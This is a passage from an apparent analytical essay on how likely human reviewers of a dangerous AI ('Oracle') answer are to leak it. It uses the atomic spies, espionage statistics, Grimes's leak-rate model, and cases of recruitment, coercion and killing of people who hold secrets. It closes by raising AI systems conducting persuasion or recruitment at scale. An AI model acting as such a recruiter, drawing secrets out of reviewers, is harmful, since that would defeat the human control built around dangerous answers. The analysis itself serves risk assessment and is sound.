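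The best Soviet sources were volunteers, which is worrying for anyone choosing reviewers. Fuchs and Hall both approached the Soviets themselves, so watching for approaches by foreign agents would not have caught them at the start. Both decided to pass on secrets when they learned what the project was. A reviewer who reads a dangerous answer might react the same way, although Fuchs and Hall probably would not have turned to Moscow if they had not already been Communists.

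OSTI estimates that espionage gave the Soviet Union its bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner. The device the Soviets tested in August 1949 was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. Guesses at the time varied much more widely. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets a year, while William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, put the saving at three to ten years.

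The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May together advanced the Soviet project by at least 18 months. To support this, its staff imagined that the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, and judged that the American project would then have been at least 18 months further along. The estimate is informed guesswork, and it left out Hall and Seborer. It also included Pontecorvo, although the staff did not know what he had passed on, if anything.

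All these estimates depend on imagining a Soviet programme without spies, but how the spying helped is fairly clear. Haynes thought that the Soviets, like later bomb builders in other countries, gained mostly from knowing which American methods had worked. Weisskopf had told the FBI much the same about Fuchs.

American officials could not be sure exactly what had leaked, even after Fuchs confessed. Members of the Joint Committee heard the full confession behind closed doors, and it was suggested that the government publish it. The argument against publishing was that couriers might have garbled some details and Fuchs might have forgotten to pass on others. He might even have confessed to leaks he never made, so that Moscow could read the secrets in newspapers. So the government kept the confession secret.

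### Did Maclean see technical secrets?

Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent, is sometimes counted among the atomic spies. OSTI describes him as a British liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and 1948. In June 1951 the Foreign Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that Maclean had dealt with the political side of atomic energy at the embassy in Washington until August 1948 and had "no access to confidential technical information" (Hansard, 1951).

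The British government had an obvious motive for playing the matter down, but the other evidence is compatible with what Morrison said. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) place Maclean in the secretariat of a meeting that December between the three wartime partners, attended by the American Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Someone in that job would have heard about the allies' plans and quarrels but would have had no need to see a weapon design. Morrison's denial was probably true, but it left out a great deal that Moscow would have liked to know.

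### A spy among the reviewers

These people got their secrets by helping to build the bomb, not by reviewing them. They worked on the project for months or years, handled its documents and talked to its experts every day. Only Fuchs is known to have served as a reviewer too. A reviewer who read one answer and couldn't copy it would probably have much less to give away, unless the answer contained the one thing an adversary was missing. The spies also belonged to a generation in which many educated people had been drawn to communism, and the country they helped was a wartime ally.

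After the war the project's scientists wanted to publish, and Groves asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draw up a policy for releasing information. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes the system that followed in 1946. A laboratory's director examined a document and, if he thought it safe, sent it to a Responsible Reviewer, an expert in the subject whom he had selected. If the two disagreed, a Senior Responsible Reviewer made the final decision, and if they agreed, an Army officer did. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, Groves appointed the four senior reviewers and gave each of them a field, such as weapons or one of the methods of separating uranium.

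In 1947, under the Atomic Energy Commission, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Most of the experts chosen in each field must have worked on the project, so the system probably gave few new people access to its secrets. But it also relied on the wartime clearances, so someone the Army had wrongly trusted in 1944 could have been well qualified to serve as a reviewer in 1947.

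Each reviewer received only the parts of the declassification guide that he needed, because Tolman's committee worried that the complete guide would give reviewers an overall picture of the project. The Army at first refused to release anything that the guide did not specifically allow. Scientists complained that the guide was supposed to leave the details to reviewers, and they won. The added discretion presumably led to better decisions, but it also gave a dishonest reviewer more room to release something harmful.

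Britain and Canada used the guide too, and by 1947 the three governments risked interpreting it differently. They held a conference in Washington from 14 to 16 November to agree on what it meant. Fuchs attended as a member of the British delegation. He had been a Soviet source for about six years, and according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, he first met a new Soviet handler in a London pub that year.

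According to the FBI's file, a British scientific office in Washington asked the commission on 22 October to clear Fuchs. Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, did so on 7 November, and the FBI had no record of anyone asking it for a check. A 1950 memo by Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, held by the Truman Library, reports an official's account that the commission had bypassed the regular security channels. The FBI had good reason in 1950 to point to other people's omissions, but Wilson confirmed that the commission's policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances, as those countries accepted American ones. Britain had vouched for Fuchs during the war, and the commission was still relying on British clearances two years after the war ended.

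Accounts differ on how much influence the conference had. *Official U.S. Discussions*, a February 1950 New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, describes it as advising on what to release from the secret list. Robert Bacher, a physicist who attended as an atomic energy commissioner, gave a narrower account in a letter to the Joint Committee's chairman that month. He wrote that the delegates had discussed how to interpret the existing guide and had spent the last day in two subcommittees, one of them on weapons and Los Alamos. Canada took no part in the weapons talks because the rules forbade discussing anything that some of those present did not already know. To the best of Bacher's recollection, Fuchs was present.

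Bacher was sure that Fuchs heard nothing new at the meeting. He said the discussion was so focused on wording that anyone who had worked even briefly at Los Alamos would have learned far more from that work. He even thought that the agreement had made the remaining secrets safer. Bacher had helped run the commission that let Fuchs in, and he was writing from memory, prompted by officials who went through the minutes with him over the telephone. But his main point is hard to dispute, because Fuchs had helped design the bomb and a meeting about the wording of a guide could hardly teach him much about it.

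He could still have learned at the conference which subjects the British and Americans most wanted to hide, and told his handler. This is the kind of attention hazard that Tolman's committee had feared from the complete guide. He could also have argued for releasing something that should have stayed secret. Bacher's letter and the FBI's file contain no evidence that he did either, and he had begun to doubt Soviet policy at about this time.

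Twelve days after the conference, Fuchs visited the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, with permission to discuss only unclassified work. He saw two instruments that had already appeared in a physics journal. A guard escorted him from the gate to the director's office, and his pass showed that he stayed for an hour and ten minutes. These precautions limited what he could learn that afternoon, but he already knew most of what the commission wanted to protect. Limiting access would be much more useful for an answer that an Oracle had just produced, because reviewers would not know the secret until someone showed it to them.

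## How likely is a leak, and how does the risk grow with the number of readers?

Historians know of four spies among the roughly 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos, or about one in 750. Wartime Los Alamos was an unusual place, and people still write about it partly because it had spies, so this high rate is a weak guide to the risk from a review panel. The panel's planners would learn more from the chance that an ordinary cleared person leaks in an ordinary year, and from a way to convert that into the chance that at least one panel member does.

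### Two hundred and nine Americans

The US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a detailed count of people who betrayed American secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 American citizens who committed or attempted espionage or a related offence in that period. The cases come mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories. The count includes people convicted in court, and people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial if the evidence against them was clear.

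Herbig grouped the 209 people by the year they began spying, not the year of their arrest, because she thought the times a person lives in affect the decision to spy. In the table, "divided loyalty" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put ahead of the United States.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
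| Succeeded in passing information | 62 | 45 | 48 |
| Volunteered | 34 of 67 | 47 | 39 of 66 |
| Had money among their motives | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Had a divided loyalty among their motives | 17 | 18 | 30 |

Many offenders who began in the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money, and the authorities caught a good number of them before they had handed anything over. More recent offenders have been older. Half of those who began after 1990 were at least forty at the time, so reaching middle age doesn't make a reviewer safe. About 60 per cent of this group volunteered, and the rest were recruited.

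Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in Herbig's recent group, which is more than half. Herbig's summary gives 28 per cent, but that is money's share of the 134 motives that the coders recorded, and many people had several. Divided loyalty was a motive for 30 people, a wish to please someone for 22, resentment for 20 and coercion for only two. The coders had to infer all this from published accounts, and spies tend to describe their own motives generously after they are caught. Few got rich, and 34 of the 50 recent offenders whose payment is known received nothing.

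Of the 67 recent offenders, 29 held no clearance when they began, but not all of them were outsiders. Across the whole period, 62 people had no clearance. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and another ten relied on what they remembered from when they had access themselves.

These ten are the study's closest equivalent to former reviewers. Robert Hoffman retired in 2011 after twenty years in the US Navy, where he worked with sensors used in submarine surveillance. FBI agents posing as Russians wrote to him, and within hours he agreed to help. He left them three batches of secrets, and the prosecutor said he had written the documents from memory. Hoffman knew his material from years of work, so his case is weaker evidence about a person who spent one afternoon reading an answer. Nobody knows whether he would have found a real buyer.

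### From cases to a rate

Across the three groups, 138 people held a clearance when they began to spy, or two a year over 69 years. The yearly number was about 1.5 up to 1979, five in the 1980s and 1.4 after that. The rate depends on how many people held clearances, which changed over the period, so any single figure for that number is an assumption. If the average was three million, about 0.7 people per million began to spy each year. If it was one million, the rate was 2 per million, and if it was five million, the rate was 0.4. At 0.7 per million, someone who holds a clearance for forty years has about one chance in 37,500 of appearing on Herbig's list.

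The true rate must be higher. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) pointed out in an earlier edition of the study, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, that open sources leave out spies whose cases remain classified, spies nobody has found, and people the government identified but chose not to prosecute, often because a trial would have exposed more secrets in court. They also thought that new laws and a change of prosecution policy in the late 1970s explained part of the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s, so the peak in the table partly reflects an increase in prosecutions.

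Discovery can also take decades. In 1983, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, who became a lawyer for several American government agencies. The public learned of her in 2013, so Herbig could include her only in the latest edition. Anyone who began spying in 2010 and has hidden it as well is still missing from that edition.

The count probably misses more leaks to journalists than any other kind of deliberate leak. Herbig found only seven instances since 1990 in which an offender gave or tried to give information to the American public, and she described the prosecution of such leaks since 2009 as unprecedented, so most earlier leakers were presumably never charged. The count also includes almost no accidental leaks. The reviewer who described the lock trick to a locksmith would not be on the list, although she too created a new holder.

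In other ways, the count overstates the risk of a leak. Nineteen of the 67 recent offenders never passed anything, and some of them might never have met a foreign agent if the FBI had not sent someone posing as one. Several others passed only unclassified material.

Accounting for what each person knew is harder. Most clearance holders presumably never see anything that a foreign government would value highly, so dividing by all of them gives too low a rate for those who do. Ana Montes, who passed intelligence to Cuba for seventeen years from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, also counts as one case, the same as a man who offered to sell something once and was caught in a sting. For a review panel, the useful quantity is the leak probability, q, which is the chance that one reviewer leaks a given answer at any time after reading it. This differs from the chance that a person becomes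 a spy, because a spy who sells some secrets may never sell that particular one.

### From one reader to many

Suppose that n reviewers read the lock answer, that each has the same leak probability q, and that nothing one of them does affects the others. Any one reviewer keeps the secret with probability 1 − q. For the secret to hold, all of them must keep it, and the probability of that is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − q)^n. In every other case somebody leaks. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

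1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, a panel of five has a 4.9 per cent chance of a leak, a panel of 50 has a 39 per cent chance, and a panel of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. As long as the panel's risk is small, it is close to the number of readers times each reader's chance of leaking, so doubling the panel nearly doubles the risk.

Some reviewers are more trustworthy than others, and the formula allows for that by multiplying together each person's own chance of not leaking. If four reviewers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, the panel's risk is 10.4 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the fifth reviewer, and removing the other four would only lower it to 10 per cent.

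Because reviewers can leak for as long as they live, a yearly rate is often more convenient. If each person has a constant chance p of leaking in any year, the chance of at least one leak among n people over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT), or about 1 − e^(−pnT) when p is small. For a given p, the risk depends only on the product nT, so five people who hold a secret for forty years carry the same risk as fifty who hold it for four (200 person-years in both cases).

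No real person has a constant rate of leaking. Fuchs and Hall turned to Soviet intelligence when they learned what they were working on, which suggests that the risk can be highest at the start. But Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of known spies had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a bereavement, in the months before they decided to spy, and crises can come at any age. A constant rate averages many low-risk years with a few high-risk ones. It also doesn't reflect that some answers stop being dangerous.

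### An estimate from three scandals

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to measure p for conspiracies rather than review panels. He wanted to know whether people could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer without somebody talking, so he needed to estimate how often people talk.

He took it from three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was watching internet users on a vast scale. Grimes counted 30,000 people over six years.
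- Peter Buxtun revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had been studying African-American men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them penicillin. Grimes counted 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory in 1998, after writing hundreds of letters to his superiors. Grimes counted 500 people over six years.

Next he assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. For the NSA, an even chance of exposure within six years corresponds to a rate of about 0.116 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 6). Grimes treated this as the chance that at least one of the 30,000 people would leak in a given year, which implies a chance of 4.09 in a million per person a year. The same steps give 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI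 laboratory, about sixty times the NSA figure.

Grimes used his lowest estimate of the leak rate throughout, to give secrets the best chance of lasting. Even at that rate, a fake Moon landing known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed in under four years. He also calculated how many people could share a secret that needs constant upkeep with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The limit is about 2,500 people for five years and 125 for a century. If the same rate applied to reviewers, a panel of five would be very unlikely to leak.

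### The mistake about people who die

When a secret needs no new people after the event, the number of holders falls as they die. A review panel that has withheld an answer is in this position, so this part of the model matters more here than it did to Grimes, who got it wrong. For 5,000 conspirators aged forty at the start, his curve rose to a 38 per cent chance of failure after 29 years and then fell, but the chance that a secret has already leaked cannot fall over time.

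The cumulative chance of a leak cannot fall over time, because a secret that has leaked by the twenty-ninth year has still leaked by the fiftieth. Three days after publication, a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), explained why Grimes's estimate falls. Grimes had put a changing rate into an equation that holds only for a fixed one, so in effect he applied the low rate of the final years to the whole period.

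Grimes agreed in his reply that a changing number of conspirators needed a different treatment, but he noted that his main results had assumed a constant number and that the mistake made secrets look safer than they were. His formal correction, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published on 1 March, adds up the yearly rate over the whole period instead of multiplying the final rate by the number of years, and the resulting curves always rise.

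The correction also changed the 5 per cent limit for a single event, which the original paper had put at around 650 participants aged forty. The new figure is about 1,328, but it covers only the first ten years, so the two aren't comparable. Over the participants' whole lives, the corrected formula and Grimes's own mortality figures give a limit of about 380 people, little more than half the original. The lifetime limit is the relevant one for people who can't unlearn what they have read.

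Grimes's formula also caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so a secret shared by the entire human race would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. This cap is odd, but it makes no difference to small panels.

Martin Robbins, in the same discussion, thought the paper had a bigger problem than its faulty part. Without that part, he argued, only a standard probability curve remained, and three cases that gave such different answers could not supply a general value for p. The editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that applying familiar mathematics to a new question was good science. Bauch was right about the mathematics, but estimates that span a sixtyfold range are not much help in choosing between a panel of five and a panel of fifty.

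### Secrets that never came out

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosopher's critique of the paper, Hagen (2022) raised the more basic objection that Grimes looked only at secrets that had come out. Nobody can list the secrets that people have kept successfully, so nobody knows what fraction of all secrets were exposed. If many were kept, Grimes's rate is too high. Grimes had admitted this possibility, but he thought his other choices lowered his estimate so much that the true rate was probably higher.

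One of those choices was to count an organisation's whole staff as people who knew the secret. Grimes conceded that far fewer than 30,000 people at the NSA would have known about the surveillance programme. If 300 of them did, the rate is a hundred times higher, about 410 in a million. Hagen thought that an institution's size is almost no guide to how many people inside it share a secret. That seems right, and it means that nobody can correct the figure without knowing who had read what.

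Hagen also disputed the dates of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, on the ground that the study became unethical when doctors had penicillin and withheld it. Hagen replied that the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Counting 40 years instead of 25 would lower the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen then claimed that this one case proves Grimes's analysis invalid, because it shows that several thousand people can keep a secret for four decades. But one case can't show that such secrets usually last, and Tuskegee was hardly a secret among doctors, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

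Hagen observed that leaks often fail to expose anything. Before Snowden, the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney and an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, had all disclosed something about the surveillance, and little came of it. A group of African-American professionals sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded in exposing the study.

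Grimes's rate measures how often the public comes to accept that a secret is true. A dangerous answer can do harm without public acceptance if it leaks to one person who wants to use it, because that person can test it directly, for example by trying a lock trick on a lock. An estimate based on public scandals therefore leaves out the quiet leaks that a panel should fear most.

There is also reason to think the same estimate is too high for reviewers. All three of Grimes's leakers were exposing what they took to be wrongdoing. A conscientious person has good reason to reveal wrongdoing, but usually has good reason to keep quiet about a way to hurt people. The exception is a reviewer who thinks the public needs the information to protect itself, like the panel member who wants to warn householders about their locks. Snowden's case shows how little vetting can do about such a person, since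 he had authorised access and apparently published because of what he had read.

### How Los Alamos compares

If all 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos had worked there for three years, they would have accumulated 9,000 person-years. Four spies in that time is roughly 440 per million people per year, or nearly 110 times Grimes's figure. This understates the rate, because the laboratory started with far fewer people.

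Grimes's way of deriving a rate from the date of exposure explains little of the gap. Counting one leaker, Snowden, in the NSA's 180,000 person-years gives 5.6 leakers per million person-years, close to Grimes's figure. The choice of whom to count matters far more. The whole Manhattan Project had about 200,000 people. Assuming ten spies among them over three years, to include some of those known only by code names, would give a rate of 17 per million person-years, only four times Grimes's.

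Applying each figure to a panel shows the difference between the Los Alamos rate and the others more clearly. The table assumes that every reader lives another forty years and that the rate never changes.

| Where the rate comes from | Leakers per million people per year | Chance that at least one of 5 readers leaks | Chance that at least one of 50 readers leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig's cleared offenders, if three million people held clearances | 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
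| Grimes's lowest estimate | 4 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| The whole Manhattan Project, allowing ten spies | 17 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Grimes's highest estimate, from the FBI laboratory | 245 | 5% | 39% |
| Technical staff at Los Alamos | 440 | 8% | 59% |

The lower rows are a better guide to review panels in one respect, because the upper rows count many people who knew nothing worth leaking, while every panel member knows the dangerous information. But the places in the lower rows are in the table because somebody leaked, so Hagen's objection to Grimes applies to Los Alamos too. The Los Alamos rate also comes from three exceptional years, so applying it to forty years is doubtful. A carefully chosen panel in peacetime would probably leak less than Los Alamos did, though it is hard to say how much less.

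A planner who can't decide between the rates should average the leak probabilities they imply rather than pick a rate from the middle of the list. If Grimes's lowest estimate and the Los Alamos rate seem equally likely to be right, the chance of a leak from a panel of five is the average of 0.08 per cent and about 8.5 per cent, or a little over 4 per cent. That is half the pessimistic figure and about fifty times the optimistic one. The high rates account for nearly all of the risk until better evidence rules them out.

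### Friends who leak together

The formula assumes that reviewers decide separately whether to leak, but spies very often don't. Of the 27 people in Herbig's recent group who were recruited, eight were recruited by a friend and three by a relative. Velazquez befriended Montes when both were studying in Washington and brought her to Cuban intelligence, for which Montes was by far the more valuable source. Jim Nicholson, a former CIA officer serving a long sentence for selling secrets to Russia, used his son Nathan to sell Moscow more of what he remembered. Greenglass, one of the atomic spies, was also recruited through a relative, his brother-in-law.

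People can also leak for the same reason without knowing about each other, as Fuchs and Hall did. Drake, Binney and Snowden all objected to the same surveillance. If five reviewers vote to withhold an answer that would have let householders protect themselves, and a wave of burglaries follows, guilt may give all five a reason to leak it at the same time.

Connections between reviewers can slightly lower the chance that a panel leaks. Suppose five reviewers come from one circle of friends. There is one chance in ten that the circle sympathises with some cause, in which case each member has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. Otherwise, none of them would leak. Each reviewer's chance of leaking is still 1 per cent on average, but the chance of at least one leak is 4.1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for five unconnected people with the same average, because the friends' leaks tend to happen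 together.

But the chance that two given members both leak is ten times higher, at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. When every reviewer has read the whole answer, a second leak does less harm than the first, though it can confirm what the first leaker said.

When a secret is divided into parts that are useless alone, the risk depends largely on whether one leak leads to another. Suppose two reviewers each read half of an answer and each have a 1 per cent chance of deciding to leak. If they are strangers, both halves get out once in 10,000 cases. If they are close friends, and the first to decide to leak has a 50 per cent chance of persuading the other, both halves get out about once in 100 cases, the same risk as letting one of them read the whole answer.

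## How are people who know dangerous things recruited, coerced or attacked?

A reviewer who would never offer a secret to anyone may still be sought out by someone who wants it. This is Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard, in which possessing information makes a person "a potential target or object of dislike". One of his examples is the 1932 death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, who apparently killed herself after a quarrel with him. Because this was politically embarrassing, officials gave the cause as appendicitis. The people who had found her body were in grave danger because they knew otherwise. The Soviet state later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate, after a trial on supposedly unrelated charges.

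The danger comes from what other people believe a person knows. In the lock example, the second administrator had access to the answer but never read it. A burglar who wants the trick can't check the access records, so he might threaten her anyway.

### From dinner to documents

Herbig describes how one recruiter, Tai Shen Kuo, worked. Kuo came to Louisiana from Taiwan on a tennis scholarship, became an American citizen and imported furniture. He made friends easily. A contact who worked for the Chinese government became his handler (the person who directs a spy and receives what he collects) and encouraged him to learn what he could from friends with government jobs.

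In the late 1990s Kuo got to know James Fondren, a recently retired Air Force officer who belonged to the same country club and was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo offered him $800 to $1,500 apiece for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong. He also took Fondren to China, where they played golf with the contact. In 2001, after about four years of taking Kuo's money, Fondren went back to work for the government and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing papers for Kuo, and some of the later ones contained classified information.

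Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, met Kuo at a party in 2006. He was thinking of retiring and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan that would need partners. He bought Bergersen meals and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. He first asked for reports that were already public, and only later for restricted and classified ones. Bergersen believed everything was going to Taiwan, a friendlier country than China. Intelligence officers call this kind of deception a false flag.

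Kuo chose people who had useful knowledge and wanted something he could appear to provide, and he did them favours before he asked for secrets. Herbig explains why this works by citing research that people who receive a favour feel obliged to return it, and that each exchange makes a slightly larger one seem reasonable. She adds that this feeling leads only to some kind of helpful response, not necessarily espionage. Nobody counts the people who accept a recruiter's hospitality and never give him anything.

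Someone who has handed over a secret may come to depend on his handler, who is often the only person he can talk to about it. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed documents to Moscow on and off for fifteen years, wrote to his handlers in 2000 to complain that they had not been in touch. "I hate silence," he wrote, and asked them at least to say goodbye. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an American arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph documents in his basement until 1985. They were still in contact in 2008, when the FBI arrested Kadish and the official told him over the telephone to lie.

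A foreign service takes this much trouble because it wants a steady supply of information. A reviewer who serves on a panel for years could be worth similar patience, but one who has read a single important answer needs to talk only once to leak it.

### Who does the recruiting

Of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study, 87 were recruited rather than volunteering. A foreign intelligence service recruited 57 of them, a friend recruited 22 and a relative recruited eight. Foreign services recruited 26 of the 33 who began offending before 1980, but only 31 of the 54 who began later.

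*Espionage by the Numbers*, an earlier count by Fischer, covers 148 Americans arrested and convicted between 1945 and 1998, so it must include many of the same people. Fischer, who worked at a Defense Department security research centre, broke down their motives by how each person had become involved. Her table leaves out a few people she did not classify, and many offenders had more than one motive.

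| | Volunteers | Recruited by family or friends | Recruited by a foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 25 | 30 |
| Money | 64 | 14 | 16 |
| Disgruntlement or revenge | 32 | 1 | 5 |
| Wish to please someone | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Coercion | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Had foreign relatives | 29 | 8 | 21 |

Most of the friends and relatives who recruited others had themselves volunteered to spy. A panel's managers who watch only for foreign agents might therefore miss an approach from a fellow reviewer or a spouse. Fischer found that the foreign relatives counted in the last column played no part in the recruitment in most cases and usually came from a friendly country, so their high number may not be a warning sign.

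Volunteers outnumber recruits in both studies, but they are easier to catch. Fischer found that almost 40 per cent of volunteers were caught in the act, compared with 7 per cent of recruits. A volunteer often has to telephone or walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, whereas a recruit's handler has already arranged a way to pass on information. Recruits therefore probably make up a larger share of undetected spies than of known ones.

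### Why coercion was rare, and when it might not be

Coercion was a motive for only 11 of the 209 offenders Herbig studied. Seven of those 11 began offending before 1980, and coercion was not the main motive for anyone who began after that. Herbig thinks coercion declined because the two most common threats became less effective. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer threaten people's relatives there after 1989, and fewer people feared being exposed as homosexual. The second explanation is doubtful, because Fischer knew of no case in which homosexuality had been a significant factor.

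In Fischer's table, coercion was rare among spies as a whole, but it was a motive for six of the 30 whom a foreign service had recruited. The numbers are small, and a spy on trial has good reason to say that somebody forced him. But neither study includes people who resisted a threat and reported it, or people who suffered for refusing.

A foreign intelligence service that wants a source to supply documents for years has good reasons not to threaten him. A frightened source may go to the police, invent things or break down, and he has to return to his office every morning without arousing suspicion. Most of these reasons no longer apply if the service wants only one answer that a reviewer already remembers. An hour alone with the reviewer might be enough, and it wouldn't matter much if he went to the police afterwards.

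Lying would not necessarily protect a reviewer who is being threatened. A burglar who forces someone to explain how to open a lock can test the method before letting him go. A long technical procedure is harder to check, and an honest reviewer may have forgotten most of it, though the person threatening him might not believe that. Violence also alerts the organisation that the secret is out, but this helps only if the organisation can still do something about it.

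Herbig thought that coercion by threats of violence was conceivable, particularly from terrorists. We can't judge from the record of ordinary spies how likely this is for a handful of people known to hold something of exceptional value, because hardly any of those spies were known to hold anything so valuable. It seems unwise to assume that coercion would be as rare for these people as it was for the spies.

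### Scientists without salaries

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many people with dangerous knowledge had hardly any income. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. His staff had gone unpaid for more than five months, and he could do nothing about it.

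In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian scientists to study how many might sell their expertise abroad. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk Ball gave in 2004, the survey covered physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. About 21 per cent were willing to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as likely to consider it as the others.

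Among scientists who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had applied without success or never applied. Half the sample had received grants, so the overall figure would be about 18 or 19 per cent, not 21. The difference is perhaps because some people skipped questions. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports a sample of 602 and no difference from Russian grants.

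Ball concluded that the Western programmes worked, but the survey's funder was also running some of them, and scientists who won foreign grants may already have had better prospects at home. The nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people who mattered most. Considering a job in Iran is also very different from selling a weapon design, and some who would consider it may have wanted to do ordinary research.

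Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. His account could not include sales that nobody discovered, but a large trade in weapons secrets would have been hard to hide entirely.

Disgruntled South African scientists threatened to reveal closely guarded secrets unless they received severance pay, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a cable written as the country was winding up its weapons programme. According to an American intelligence report published by the National Security Archive, which drew on the South African press, the threat came from sixteen missile and nuclear scientists who had lost their jobs at a weapons facility of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The corporation had cut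 its staff from 8,200 to 2,900. The scientists threatened to expose, among other things, the foreign sources of the programme's specialised equipment.

The press reported a threat to reveal the secrets, not to sell them. Naming the suppliers would have embarrassed the government and several foreign companies, even if nothing about a bomb's design came out. Holders of a withheld answer could similarly threaten to reveal that the answer exists.

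Two Americans in Herbig's study tried to sell sensitive information after they retired. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer unhappy with his retirement terms, took classified Navy documents home in 1989 and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Brian Orr, who worked on the network that controls the Air Force's satellites, lost his access in 2011, retired and sold technical data for $5,000. Both buyers were undercover FBI agents. A reviewer who left on bad terms could sell what they remembered without taking any documents.

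### Killing the people who know

Some attackers want nobody to have the knowledge, and the only sure way to remove it from a holder's memory is to kill him.

Iran's nuclear scientists are the clearest modern case of such attacks. RFE/RL's *Assassinations In Iran Attributed To Israel* lists the killings. In January 2010 a bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physicist. That November a bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and a separate blast the same day wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who later headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization (Tobey 2020, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and a magnetic bomb on his car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's military research.

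Iran blamed Israel for these attacks, and sometimes the United States too. Tobey also mentions Ardeshire Hassanpour, who died in 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning, though that may have been an industrial accident. The attackers may sometimes have been wrong about their targets. TRT World's *Magnet bombs to missiles* reports that Iranian officials denied that Rezaeinejad had worked on the nuclear programme, while foreign sources linked him to it. Iran had reasons to deny it, but a person whom an enemy mistakes for a holder is in as much danger as a real one.

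The attackers had to learn who the scientists were. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iran sentenced a suspect to death in October 2017 for allegedly giving the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, information on about 30 key figures, including Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari. The charge may have been unfair, but if it was true, one leak exposed about 30 people.

These men were working on a programme that an enemy wanted to stop. An enemy has much less reason to kill the members of a panel that has refused to release an answer, because the panel isn't building anything. The reason would be stronger if a foreign government believed that the panel's own government meant to use the answer, a belief the panel could do little to disprove.

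### Can a machine do the recruiting?

Kuo needed months or years to cultivate each source. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it matters how persuasive they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments involving 6,923 participants.

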